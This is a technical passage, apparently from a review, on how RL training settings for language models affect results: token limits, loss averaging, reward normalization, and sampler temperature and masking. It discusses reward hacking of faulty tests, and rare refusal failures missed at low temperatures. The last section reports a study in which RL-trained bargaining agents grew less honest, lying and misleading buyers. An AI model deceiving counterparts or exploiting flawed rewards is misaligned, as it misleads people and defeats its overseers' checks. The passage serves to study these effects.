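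Chaudhry then doubled the token limit and tested the same models again. GRPO's lead grew from 10.9 to 15.0 points on the ordinary problems and from 3.0 to 11.5 on the hard ones, so the tests at the original limit had shown only part of what the models had learned. Scoring unfinished answers as wrong does not guarantee short answers. Training gave unfinished answers no reward, yet the GRPO models hit the limit more often than the base model did. The penalty may have had little effect early in training because the limit was far above the length of the base model's correct answers.

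A benchmark score from a model with a token limit is hard to interpret without the share of unfinished responses. Developers should at least report that share and repeat the test at a limit that few responses reach. Accuracy at any limit doesn't show whether pressure to be brief also makes the written reasoning harder to follow.

### Limits on turns and tools

Agents face limits on the number of turns as well as tokens. In *GlyphBench*'s standard games, an episode lasts at most 512 steps, and during training on the mixture of games the model could write up to 4,096 tokens per turn. An invalid action does nothing. If a turn that runs out of tokens before naming an action counts as invalid, the agent loses only that move, which is a milder penalty than a reward of zero for the entire rollout.

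Before any training on the games, Qwen3.5-4B took 72.8 turns per episode on average, and the stronger Qwen3.8-27B took 23.9. Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest that the weaker model spends longer repeating unproductive actions. If so, a turn limit would mostly stop agents that are already stuck, and treating those episodes as failures would add little noise. This may not hold for software engineering, where a competent agent can need hundreds of turns.

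Time limits on tools could have a similar effect. Suppose a full test suite takes eleven minutes and the system stops any command after ten. An agent that runs the suite gets an error and loses time, while an agent that skips it may still earn the full reward. Training could then discourage careful checking for a reason unrelated to its value. As with crashes, the system would have to distinguish badly written commands from ones that are merely slow.

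## Dividing the loss by length and reward spread

A token limit shortens answers by cutting some of them off. The way the training program averages its loss can also change answer length, even when no answer reaches the limit.

### Three ways to average

Each token contributes the clipped product of its importance ratio and its advantage. Write $S_i$ for the sum of these contributions over all tokens in rollout $i$. The program has to combine the sums from all $G$ rollouts in a group into one number. There are three main conventions:

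$$J_{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_i\frac{S_i}{|o_i|}\qquad J_{\text{DAPO}}=\frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i|o_i|}\qquad J_{\text{Dr. GRPO}}=\frac{\sum_i S_i}{G\,C}$$

The original GRPO averages the loss within each response and then across responses. *DAPO* averages over all tokens at once. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", divides by a constant $C$, such as the token limit. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* because the REINFORCE gradient contains no division by length. Changing $C$ only rescales the whole update, much as changing the learning rate would.

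Suppose a group has two correct answers and two wrong ones. Each pair has one answer of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, and every advantage has size 1. The table shows how much weight each token gets.

| Convention | Token in a 100-token answer | Token in a 1,000-token answer | Each long answer's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each response | 1/400 | 1/4,000 | 25% |
| Average over all tokens | 1/2,200 | 1/2,200 | 45% |
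| Constant of 4,000 | 1/16,000 | 1/16,000 | 45% |

GRPO's convention discourages each token of the long wrong answer a tenth as strongly as each token of the short one. The whole update matches what REINFORCE would do if the short wrong answer had an advantage of −0.01 and the long one −0.001. For the correct answers, the equivalent advantages are +0.01 and +0.001, so training favours the short one. The other two conventions treat equally good answers equally, whatever their length.

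The token average and the constant divisor differ when answer lengths change. If the long wrong answer grew to 10,000 tokens, the token average would divide by 11,200 instead of 2,200, and every token in the group would lose about four fifths of its weight. With the constant divisor, tokens in the other answers would keep the same weight.

"Averaging over all tokens" can also mean two things. *DAPO*'s formula averages over the tokens in each prompt's group of answers, which gives every prompt the same total weight. *ARLArena* (2026), a study of training methods for agents, averages over the tokens in the whole batch, so prompts with longer answers get more weight. If one prompt leads to answers of 1,000 tokens and another to answers of 10,000, the second gets 91% of the weight under this definition.

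### Wrong answers that keep growing

When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL alone, the model's responses grew steadily longer. Many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues suggested that some of the growth may instead come from dividing the loss by length, if this penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses became longer in both runs as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, whereas Dr. GRPO limited their growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO and was about as accurate. The two methods differed in the same way on a Llama model that had received extra training on mathematical text.

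Dr. GRPO also removes the division by reward spread, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from length normalization alone. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives some independent support. It compared two versions of a simpler training method, and the version that learned from both correct and wrong answers produced longer outputs than the one that learned only from correct answers.

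Some other reproductions of R1-Zero used PPO, whose published objective doesn't divide by length. But Liu and colleagues checked five open-source PPO implementations and found that all of them did, some since before GRPO existed. They suspect the habit comes from pretraining, where programs pack text into sequences of a fixed length. Dividing by length is harmless there because the length never changes, but in RL it varies from one response to the next.

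Longer responses alone are therefore poor evidence of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues found phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" in the answers of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero. They also found that R1-Zero's responses with more self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. But not all of the growth in length is an artefact, since Dr. GRPO's responses also lengthened while the model was improving.

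*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) helps separate useful growth in answer length from the rest by comparing models trained with several kinds and strengths of length penalty. Accuracy often rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. For Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, the best penalized model scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while the model trained with *DAPO*'s token averaging and no penalty scored 19.5% with answers of over 12,000 tokens. Giving every token equal weight therefore doesn't stop answers from becoming too long.

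Yet when Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem, the most common answer kept getting more accurate as length increased, even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped rising. The longer-reasoning models gave the right answer most often on more problems, but their individual attempts differed from it more frequently. A developer who sees responses getting longer should compare the lengths of correct and wrong answers, and check how often repeated attempts agree.

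### Do the fixes work better?

*DAPO* introduced token averaging for a reason that partly overlaps with the argument for Dr. GRPO. Very long responses often contained gibberish and repetition, and GRPO's averaging penalized each of those tokens too weakly. The model also learned too little from good long responses. The change added only one point to the AIME 2024 score, although *DAPO* credits it with more stable training and healthier growth in response length.

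Other tests also found modest effects. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct answers with training on only wrong answers, then repeated the comparison with Liu and colleagues' version of GRPO to check for distortion from length bias. The performance trends stayed the same. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO because the contributions from correct and wrong answers roughly balance in each step. It considers the bias more serious in GSPO, which clips whole responses and so drops many more tokens. GSPO also divides by length, because the exponent $1/|o_i|$ in its ratio becomes a factor of $1/|o_i|$ in the gradient.

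Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the largest comparison. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and fitted a curve to each run to estimate the score it would eventually reach. Giving every prompt equal weight, as in *DAPO*'s formula, led to the highest estimate. But when they switched only this setting back to GRPO's in their finished recipe, in a run of 16,000 GPU-hours, the estimate stayed within their error margin of 0.02. They conclude that the setting mainly affects how fast a model learns. They measured accuracy on held-out problems from the training set, so the result gives little information about how long the wrong answers were.

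The best convention may also depend on the model. In *Part I* (2025), token averaging worked better for Qwen3-8B-Base, while GRPO's averaging worked better on most datasets for the version of Qwen3-8B trained to follow instructions. In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, which they trace to a new length effect in token averaging.

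If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. Added up over answers, the upward and downward pushes are then equal. Added up over tokens, each push is multiplied by an average length:

$$\frac{\text{total upward push}}{\text{total downward push}}=\frac{\text{average length of correct answers}}{\text{average length of wrong answers}}$$

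If wrong answers are twice as long on average, the downward push is twice as large. Huang and colleagues argue that GRPO's averaging suits models whose wrong answers are much longer than their correct ones, such as Qwen3-1.7B, and that token averaging suits models whose response lengths vary a lot but differ less between correct and wrong answers.

Calling this a bias is debatable. The REINFORCE gradient is also a sum over tokens, so the same imbalance appears in the exact gradient and in Dr. GRPO. Huang and colleagues report that the loss drifted far above zero with token averaging and stayed near zero with GRPO's averaging. However, GRPO's loss is zero by construction when all importance ratios are 1, so a loss near zero doesn't show that training is going well. The imbalance could still make individual updates noisier.

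Their own method averages the tokens of correct and wrong answers separately, then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each set. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark.

| Model and training data | GRPO's averaging | Token averaging | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *DAPO*'s problems | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
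| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, *DAPO*'s problems | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

Most of these gaps are only a point or two, and the models don't differ as consistently as the explanation implies. On *DAPO*'s problems, GRPO's averaging did better than token averaging for both models.

Balanced Aggregation also brings back some of the original problem. If all the wrong answers in a group double in length, each of their tokens gets half the weight. When a group has only one wrong answer, the rule treats it exactly as GRPO does. It would be easy to test whether this makes wrong answers get longer again.

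Recent large models average the loss in different ways. *ARLArena* lists GRPO's averaging and token averaging over the batch as the two most common in practice, and token averaging is the default in VeRL. CISPO, which MiniMax kept for its M2 models, originally divided by the number of tokens in the group. GSPO keeps GRPO's division by each response's length. Khatri and colleagues weighted prompts equally to train Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model much larger than their 8-billion-parameter model.

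### Dividing by the spread of rewards

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If rewards are 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of the answers is correct, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It is largest when half the answers are correct and approaches zero when nearly all or nearly none are, so dividing by it enlarges the advantages most on very easy and very hard prompts. Liu and colleagues call this a *difficulty bias*.

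The table below shows the effect for a group of 16. The last two columns show the total size of all the advantages in the group and how that total compares with a half-correct group's.

| Correct answers | Advantage of a correct answer, undivided | Divided | Group's total, undivided | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 44% | 66% |
| 1 | 0.94 | 3.87 | 23% | 48% |

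With 14 or 15 correct answers the totals are the same, but the few wrong answers get the large advantages, which are negative. Groups of medium difficulty still contribute most, but by a smaller margin after the division. Groups where every answer scores the same have no reward signal under either rule, and many recipes filter them out.

The division changes what the training is trying to maximize. Without it, the average update for a prompt follows $\nabla_\theta p$, the direction that raises the success rate fastest. With it, and with large groups, the update follows

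$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\,p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big)$$

Raising the success rate from 1% to 2%, or from 98% to 99%, then counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

Dividing by the reward spread could help reinforce behaviour that a developer wants to keep. If a model refuses a dangerous request in 15 of 16 rollouts, the one failure gets an advantage of −3.87 instead of −0.94, so training corrects it about four times as strongly. But the division amplifies mistakes in the reward just as much. If the only rewarded answer in 16 exploits a faulty test, it gets an advantage of +3.87. These examples follow from the formula; the experiments on normalization measured accuracy, not refusals or exploits. *Part I* mentions a related concern from the developers of REINFORCE++, another RL method, who argue that normalizing within a single prompt can encourage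 reward hacking. They divide by the spread over the whole batch instead.

Graded rewards can cause a more extreme version of the problem. Suppose a second model scores eight answers, giving four of them 0.81 and four 0.80. After the division, the higher-scoring answers have an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as if half the answers had been perfect and half worthless.

*Part I* tested the division on Qwen3 models. On easy problems, nearly all rewards soon became the same, so dividing by their tiny standard deviation enlarged the gradients and made training unstable. Leaving out the division fixed this. On hard problems, the rewards stayed varied and the division made little difference. The most reliable combination subtracted the group's average but divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the comparison within each prompt and gives all prompts the same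 divisor. Khatri and colleagues got similar results from dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's, and not dividing at all. They chose the batch version because it was marginally better. Since the instability appears mostly on easy data, a developer who trains on mixed difficulty has more reason to avoid the group version than these similar results suggest.

When the reward is a sum of several parts, the division also makes the weight of each part depend on how much the others vary within the group. Suppose an agent earns 1 for finishing a task and 0.1 for following a security rule. In a group where every rollout finishes the task and half follow the rule, the standard deviation is 0.05, and following the rule raises a rollout's advantage by 2. If half the rollouts also fail the task, independently of whether they follow the rule, the standard deviation is about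 0.5 and following the rule raises the advantage by only 0.2, so training enforces the rule about ten times as strongly in the first group as in the second.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of interaction. The variance of a summed reward is the sum of the covariances between all its parts, so a part with a large numerical range can dominate the total. In the paper's three-reward example, one reward's variance makes up 91% of it. The method replaces the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on the scale of each reward. In the security example, following the rule would be worth 0.1 in the first group and about 0.07 in the second with this method.

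The CorrGRPO experiments trained coding models with a sum of seven rewards, including ones for valid syntax, passing tests and running fast. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over four programming benchmarks was 47.6% before training, 47.3% after ordinary GRPO and 51.5% after CorrGRPO. At smaller sizes, CorrGRPO beat GRPO by 0.8 to 2.3 points. The paper also reports a better balance between usefulness and security in agents. The choice of divisor seems to matter more with several rewards than it does in mathematics with a single reward.

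### When splitting a batch changes the divisor

All the formulas above assume that the program adds up the whole batch before it divides. A batch rarely fits on one GPU, so the program splits it into parts, computes a gradient for each, and combines the results. If it divides before adding up the whole batch, it trains with a different convention from the one in the paper or the configuration file.

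Suppose a batch has 10,000 tokens and the loss is meant to be averaged over all of them, so each token should have a weight of 1/10,000. One GPU receives 1,000 of the tokens and another receives 9,000. If each GPU averages over its own tokens and the program then averages the two results, each token on the first GPU has a weight of 1/2,000, nine times the 1/18,000 for each token on the second. The same thing happens on a single GPU that processes its batch in several parts. If each part holds one response, the result is exactly GRPO's averaging, and the length bias returns even though the program is set to average over tokens.

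Packing can cause the opposite error. To use memory well, engineers often fill each part with about the same number of tokens. One part might hold a single response of 8,000 tokens, and another might hold eight responses of 1,000. Under GRPO's rule, each of the nine responses should have a weight of 1/9. If the program averages the responses in each part and then averages the two parts, the long response gets a weight of 1/2 and each short one gets 1/16, so the long response counts eight times as much as each short one. This split would not change a token average, because the two parts contain the same number of tokens.

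Agents complicate this further because one rollout may reach the trainer as several samples. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) explains that the number of samples often depends on incidental details, such as the software tokenizing the same text differently on a later turn. In its example, rollout A has two samples, of 50 and 100 tokens, rollout B has three samples of 30 tokens each, and rollout C has one sample of 40 tokens. The table shows each rollout's share of the weight.

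| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average each sample, then average the samples | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Average over all tokens | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Average each rollout, then average the rollouts | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Under the first rule, B gets half the weight only because the software happened to split it into three pieces. *Agent Lightning v1.0* prefers the last rule, which the training library slime uses. This rule removes the effect of splitting, but for a rollout in one piece it is the same as the original GRPO rule, so long failures are again penalized less per token than short ones. Averaging over all tokens avoids both problems but gives long rollouts most of the weight.

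Masking also requires a choice of divisor, which can be the number of tokens kept or the number before masking. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) trained on a selected 20% of tokens and tested both. Dividing by the number of selected tokens makes the update about five times as large as dividing by the total. A comparison between two masks, or between training with and without one, can therefore reflect the size of the update instead of the value of the tokens. The same ambiguity arises when a recipe leaves unfinished or stale rollouts out of the loss.

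To avoid these errors, the program can first count the tokens or responses in the whole batch and use that count as the divisor for every part. Dr. GRPO's constant divisor is safer still, because the sums over the parts add up to the same total however the batch is split. Engineers can check their code by computing the gradient for one batch with two different splits. The results should be identical apart from rounding.

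## Temperature and other sampler settings

The training program can only weight the loss on tokens that the inference engine has sampled. Engineers can adjust the policy's probabilities before the engine samples from them, so that it favours likely tokens more or less strongly or never picks unlikely ones.

### What temperature does

Sampling temperature sets how strongly the engine favours likely tokens. In the form that *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives, the engine raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

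$$\pi_T(a)=\frac{\pi(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b\pi(b)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures bring them closer together. As $T$ approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, in which the engine always picks the most likely token.

Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, so the odds are 9 to 1. At a temperature of 0.6 the odds become $9^{1/0.6}\approx39$ to 1, and at 1.2 they become about 6.2 to 1. The last column shows the probability that at least one rollout in a group of 16 contains the rarer token, if each rollout faces this choice once.

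| Temperature | Likelier token | Rarer token | Groups of 16 with the rarer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 33% |
| 1.0 | 90% | 10% | 81% |
| 1.2 | 86.2% | 13.8% | 91% |

If the rarer token begins a better method, two thirds of the groups at a temperature of 0.6 contain no example of that method, so the reward can't reinforce it in those groups. Likewise, training can't penalize a mistake that doesn't appear in any rollout.

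### Sampling at one temperature and scoring at another

At a temperature of 0.6, the inference engine picks the rarer of two tokens 2.5% of the time. If the training engine scores the same token at a temperature of 1, it calculates a probability of 10%, four times as high, even though both engines use the same weights. The effect on training depends on which temperature each engine uses and which probability the inference engine records.

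- If both engines use 0.6, the importance ratio is 1, as it should be. The update then improves the policy as it behaves at 0.6, which may not be the temperature that users choose.
- If the inference engine records 0.025 and the training engine calculates 0.10, the ratio is 4. This is the right weight for estimating how the policy would do at a temperature of 1. But if GRPO clips this ratio, it drops the token from successful rollouts, as it can with stale data, and discourages it four times as strongly in failed ones.
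- If the inference engine records the unadjusted 0.10, the ratio is 1 when it should be 4, and nothing corrects for how rarely the engine picked the token.

The last error is easy to make because vLLM records unadjusted probabilities unless engineers request the adjusted ones (Pan, 2026, *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*).

The effect of a low temperature can compound if it is left uncorrected, because the policy can drift towards the sampler, as Marek and Ryabinin describe. If the policy matched the sampler's probabilities, it would give the rarer token a probability of 2.5%, and the engine, still sampling at a temperature of 0.6, would then pick that token only about 0.2% of the time.

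### Top-p, top-k and the sampling mask

Engineers can also exclude unlikely tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, and *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both can interact with temperature. With top-p at 0.95, both tokens in the example above stay in the set at a temperature of 1. If the engine first applies a temperature of 0.6, the more likely token alone reaches 97.5%, so top-p excludes the other.

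Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.11, and the rest of the vocabulary shares the remaining 0.04. Top-p at 0.95 keeps the first three and rescales them to 0.625, 0.260 and 0.115. The training engine still assigns 0.04 to tokens that the inference engine cannot sample here.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses top-p and top-k during RL because they keep extremely unlikely tokens out of the training data. To remove the mismatch, the inference engine saves the set of allowed tokens at each position, called the *sampling mask*, and the training engine applies the same mask. For a token $a$ in the allowed set $S$, the training engine then uses

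$$\pi_S(a)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\sum_{b\in S}\pi_\theta(b)}$$

in place of $\pi_\theta(a)$. DeepSeek reports that top-p with this mask helped preserve language consistency. It gives no figures, and its reward also includes a term for language consistency, so the mask's own contribution is unclear.

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes an earlier use of masking in RL. Its algorithm, NLPO, restricts the policy to tokens in the top-p set of an older copy of itself and updates that copy at regular intervals.

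*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) lists Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 and Cognition's SWE-1.7 among the later systems that reapply the mask. Some training libraries recalculate the set of allowed tokens instead of storing it. When Wang and colleagues did this, about 0.06% of sampled tokens, or about six in a 10,000-token response, fell outside the recalculated set because of numerical differences between the engines. The researchers added those tokens back to the set.

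### How the sampler changes entropy

Without the mask, updates change the probabilities of the excluded tokens only indirectly. These probabilities fall when an update raises those of the sampled tokens, and rise when an update lowers them. With exact sampling, these effects would cancel on average because the unlikely tokens would sometimes be sampled and updated directly.

The direction of the drift therefore depends on whether the total upward or downward push is larger. Token averaging gives more weight to long answers, which fail more often. If unfinished answers count as wrong, the downward pushes are larger, so probability moves to the excluded tokens and entropy rises. If the program leaves unfinished answers out of the loss but counts them as zeros in the group average, the upward pushes are larger and entropy falls. A temperature below 1 also lowers entropy because it makes the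 engine pick unlikely tokens too rarely, and a temperature above 1 raises it.

Wang and colleagues confirmed this on Qwen3.5-2B, training it on mathematics with one update per batch. The table gives the average change in entropy per step, in thousandths. Entropy started at about 0.30, and the training engine used a temperature of 1 throughout.

| Sampler | Unfinished answers left out | Unfinished answers scored as wrong |
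|---|---|---|
| Exact sampling | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Temperature 0.7 | −13.5 | +20.3 |
| Temperature 1.2 | +21.5 | −11.6 |
| Top-k 20, then top-p 0.95 | −9.4 | +11.9 |
| The same, with the allowed set reapplied | +0.1 | −0.7 |

Comparing the two treatments of unfinished answers at a temperature of 0.7 would lead to the opposite conclusion about entropy from comparing them at 1.2. The same drift appeared in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, but the change in entropy was about an eighth as large.

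Importance ratios remove very little of the drift that top-p and top-k cause. In the three-token example, the ratio is 0.96 for every allowed token, so it only makes the whole update slightly smaller. In the experiment, 98% of the difference between the two treatments remained with importance ratios applied. With four clipped updates per batch instead of one, the difference was about seven times as large.

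When unfinished answers counted as wrong, accuracy on held-out problems in longer runs with top-k and top-p fell from 46% to 28% by step 25 and to zero by step 50. Each update moves more probability to the excluded tokens when they already hold more, so the shift speeds up. With the allowed set reapplied, the same model reached 69% by step 100.

Wang and colleagues also continued training a 9-billion-parameter model that scored 78.7%. Ten more steps with top-k and top-p lowered its score to 75.3%, but reapplying the allowed set during training raised it to 84.2%, about the same as exact sampling. Part of that gain may be recovery from 20 earlier training steps that didn't reapply the set.

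Most developers who disclose their sampler settings avoid these failures. Wang and colleagues surveyed technical reports and public recipes, and found that 7 of the 55 that disclosed their training sampler used a mismatched one without correcting for the mismatch. Another 50, including most reports on large models, didn't disclose their sampler.

### Comparing temperatures during training

Low temperatures tend to stop learning early. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, a run at 0.6 either started with very low entropy or lost nearly all of it within about 100 steps, and then stagnated. A temperature of 1.0 gave a much stronger learning signal early on, although entropy still fell eventually.

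*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* compared three temperatures in the second stage of its mathematics training. Its entropy figures include the effect of temperature, and its accuracy figures come from tests at a temperature of 0.6.

| Training temperature | Entropy during training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | – | 62.0% | 48.4% | 43.8% |
| 0.6 | from 0.15, staying below 0.2 | 64.6% | 52.4% | 45.6% |
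| 0.85 | from 0.26 to 0.38 | 67.6% | 56.8% | 47.1% |
| 1.0 | from 0.40 to 0.22 | 65.3% | 56.7% | 45.7% |

The highest temperature, 1.0, gave the most varied rollouts at first but ended with lower entropy than a temperature of 0.85. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* suggests that the model settled on answers it already knew because its early rewards were 3–4% lower at 1.0. The paper's rule of thumb is to choose a temperature that keeps entropy near 0.3. This is more useful than a fixed temperature because models start with different entropies, but it comes from tuning on one family of models.

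The best temperature also depends on the task. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on code at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Lower temperatures kept entropy steadier but produced worse results, while higher ones risked an entropy explosion.

A high temperature doesn't prevent entropy collapse. *Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a run of about 16,000 GPU-hours that sampled at a temperature of 1.2, and reports that raising the temperature only delayed the decline in entropy. A KL penalty combined with clipping limits that let unlikely tokens gain more probability worked better.

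Entropy is only an indirect measure of variety. Chaudhry measured variety directly for GRPO at a temperature of 1.0 by giving each model 64 attempts at each of 100 problems. The base model solved 98% of the problems at least once, and the trained models solved about 96%. Single attempts succeeded far more often after training, so the models became more reliable without solving a wider range of problems. Comparing several training temperatures this way would show whether hotter sampling changes this result.

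### Schedules, mixtures and stale data

*Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) warns that the ranking of temperatures can reverse during a training run, which makes short trials unreliable. It proposes sampling every prompt at several temperatures at once. The program must then use each rollout's own temperature to calculate its importance ratio.

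*TGRL* (2026) pairs rollouts sampled at a temperature of 0.3 with rollouts sampled at a higher temperature. On a 4-billion-parameter model, setting the higher temperature to 1.2 gave the fastest progress over the first 150 steps. Above 1.2, the model learned more slowly but remained competitive. Performance collapsed only when the two temperatures were too close together.

There is less evidence so far that changing the temperature during training helps. Pan raised the temperature steadily from 0.8 to 1.0 and ended within one percentage point of a run fixed at 0.8. Pan also tested a controller that raised the temperature when too many groups had uniform rewards. The controller made no difference when weights were refreshed every 96 updates. When they were refreshed every 192 updates, it raised the temperature to 1.05 and accuracy collapsed to 19%.

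With stale data, a lower sampling temperature can prevent training from collapsing. Pan trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K with a refresh every 192 updates and truncated importance sampling with a cap of 2. At a temperature of 1, all three runs reached about 81% accuracy, collapsed around step 190 and finished between 47% and 61%. Pan then lowered the inference engine's temperature to 0.8, left the training engine at 1 and recorded the adjusted probabilities. All three runs finished at 85–86%. A lower learning rate also prevented the collapse, but the model finished 3 to 7 points behind.

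Pan's explanation is that a cooler sampler draws fewer unlikely tokens, whose probabilities diverge fastest between the two versions of the policy. But with a refresh every 288 updates, accuracy dropped sharply at every temperature tested, and 0.6 did worse than 0.8. The cap may contribute to this. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the rarer token needs a weight of 1.7 at a temperature of 0.8, which is under the cap, and a weight of 4 at 0.6, which is over it.

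Pan trained successfully with different temperatures in the two engines by using importance weights to correct for the difference. Pan's runs without the correction collapsed, finishing between 3% and 35%. This is consistent with the drift that Wang and colleagues measured at a temperature of 0.7, since their temperature runs didn't use these weights either. Exact weights can correct for a lower temperature because it makes unlikely tokens rarer but never excludes them, whereas top-p excludes some tokens entirely and can't be corrected this way.

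The best temperature for fresh rollouts can be too high for stale ones. A developer who lengthens the refresh interval to save time should retest the temperature.

### Sampling from the finished model

Users often run a model at different settings from those used in training. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* trained best at a temperature of 0.85 but gave the best average test results at 0.6. This is reasonable, because training benefits from varied attempts, while a user usually wants the single most reliable one. But it means that the reward shaped the model on a different distribution of answers from the one users see.

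RL can make a model less sensitive to sampling temperature. Chaudhry's base model scored 67.3% with greedy decoding but only 42.5% at a temperature of 1.0. After GRPO training at 1.0, it averaged about 74–79% with greedy decoding and 70–77% at 1.0. Some of this change comes from format, since a control run that rewarded any finished response with an explicit answer, right or wrong, raised the score at 1.0 to 60.3% while greedy accuracy fell slightly. More concentrated token probabilities may also contribute, because temperature has little effect when one token has nearly all the probability. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) argues that GRPO with a reward for the whole answer reduces token-level entropy, and that a KL penalty usually weakens this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

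Trained models differ greatly in how they respond to higher temperatures. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open models without training any of them. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, while the other seven lost at most 10. The six mostly failed by running to the token limit or never stating an answer, and their share of wrong answers didn't rise. Top-p and similar settings recovered most of the loss at 1.3, but didn't help already stable models at 0.7 or 1.0.

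Two of the models share a base, Llama-3.1-8B, and differ only in their later training. One lost 38 points and the other 19, so later training can affect fragility. La Rosa did not vary the RL temperature, so the experiment can't show whether temperature affects fragility too.

Accuracy tests can also miss rare behaviour that depends on temperature. Suppose a single token determines whether a model refuses a dangerous request, and the model refuses 99% of the time at a temperature of 1.0. By the temperature formula, it would comply with about 0.05% of such requests at 0.6 and 2.1% at 1.2. A safety test of 1,000 requests at 0.6 would more likely than not find no failures. RL at 0.6 would also rarely correct them, because fewer than 1% of groups of 16 responses would contain a failure, compared with 15% at 1.0. Real refusals depend on more than one token, so the actual rates could differ widely,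 but developers can measure them by repeating safety tests at the highest temperature they let users choose.

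## Evidence on honesty, reward-seeking and readable reasoning

To learn how a training setting affects honesty or reward-seeking, researchers have to train the same model twice with only that setting changed, then measure the behavior in both versions. Repeating a safety test at several temperatures shows how a finished model behaves, but not which training setting caused the behavior. Few experiments come close to the two-model comparison. Most of the evidence comes from studies that change the amount of RL or the reward, and the rest is theoretical.

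### GRPO and CISPO in a bargaining game

One study did compare two losses and measure honesty. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to haggle over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer has a maximum price and the seller a minimum. In each round, both make an offer and send a message. Once the buyer's bid reaches the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint of the two offers. The reward is the share of the gap between the two limits that the trained side captures, or zero if there is no deal. If the limits are $1 and $2 and the price is $1.20, the buyer earns 0.8. The reward does not depend on whether the messages are true.

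A second model, GPT-5.2, read each conversation, knowing both limits, and scored honesty from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true statements, and 2 means withholding information without lying. The researchers trained the model once with GRPO, clipping at the usual 0.2, and once with CISPO, which keeps the tokens that GRPO would drop. In the CISPO run, they capped token weights at 5. The table shows the change in honesty score compared with the untrained model.

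| Trained side | Who knows the other's limit | GRPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | only the buyer | −0.35 | −0.36 |
| Seller | only the seller | −0.44 | −0.72 |
| Seller | neither | −0.74 | −0.85 |
| Both, playing each other (seller's score) | neither | −0.24 | −0.43 |

The choice of loss had no detectable effect on the buyer. When the two trained buyers negotiated in identical scenarios, their honesty differed by 0.013 points (p = 0.78), and they paid almost the same prices.

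CISPO's seller, by contrast, lost more honesty in every comparison, and a second judge from another developer, GLM 5.2, also rated it the least honest of the RL-trained agents. The seller also bargained harder. Its average deal cost the buyer slightly more than the buyer's maximum, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for GRPO. CISPO may have made the seller less honest, or it may have pushed the same strategy further.

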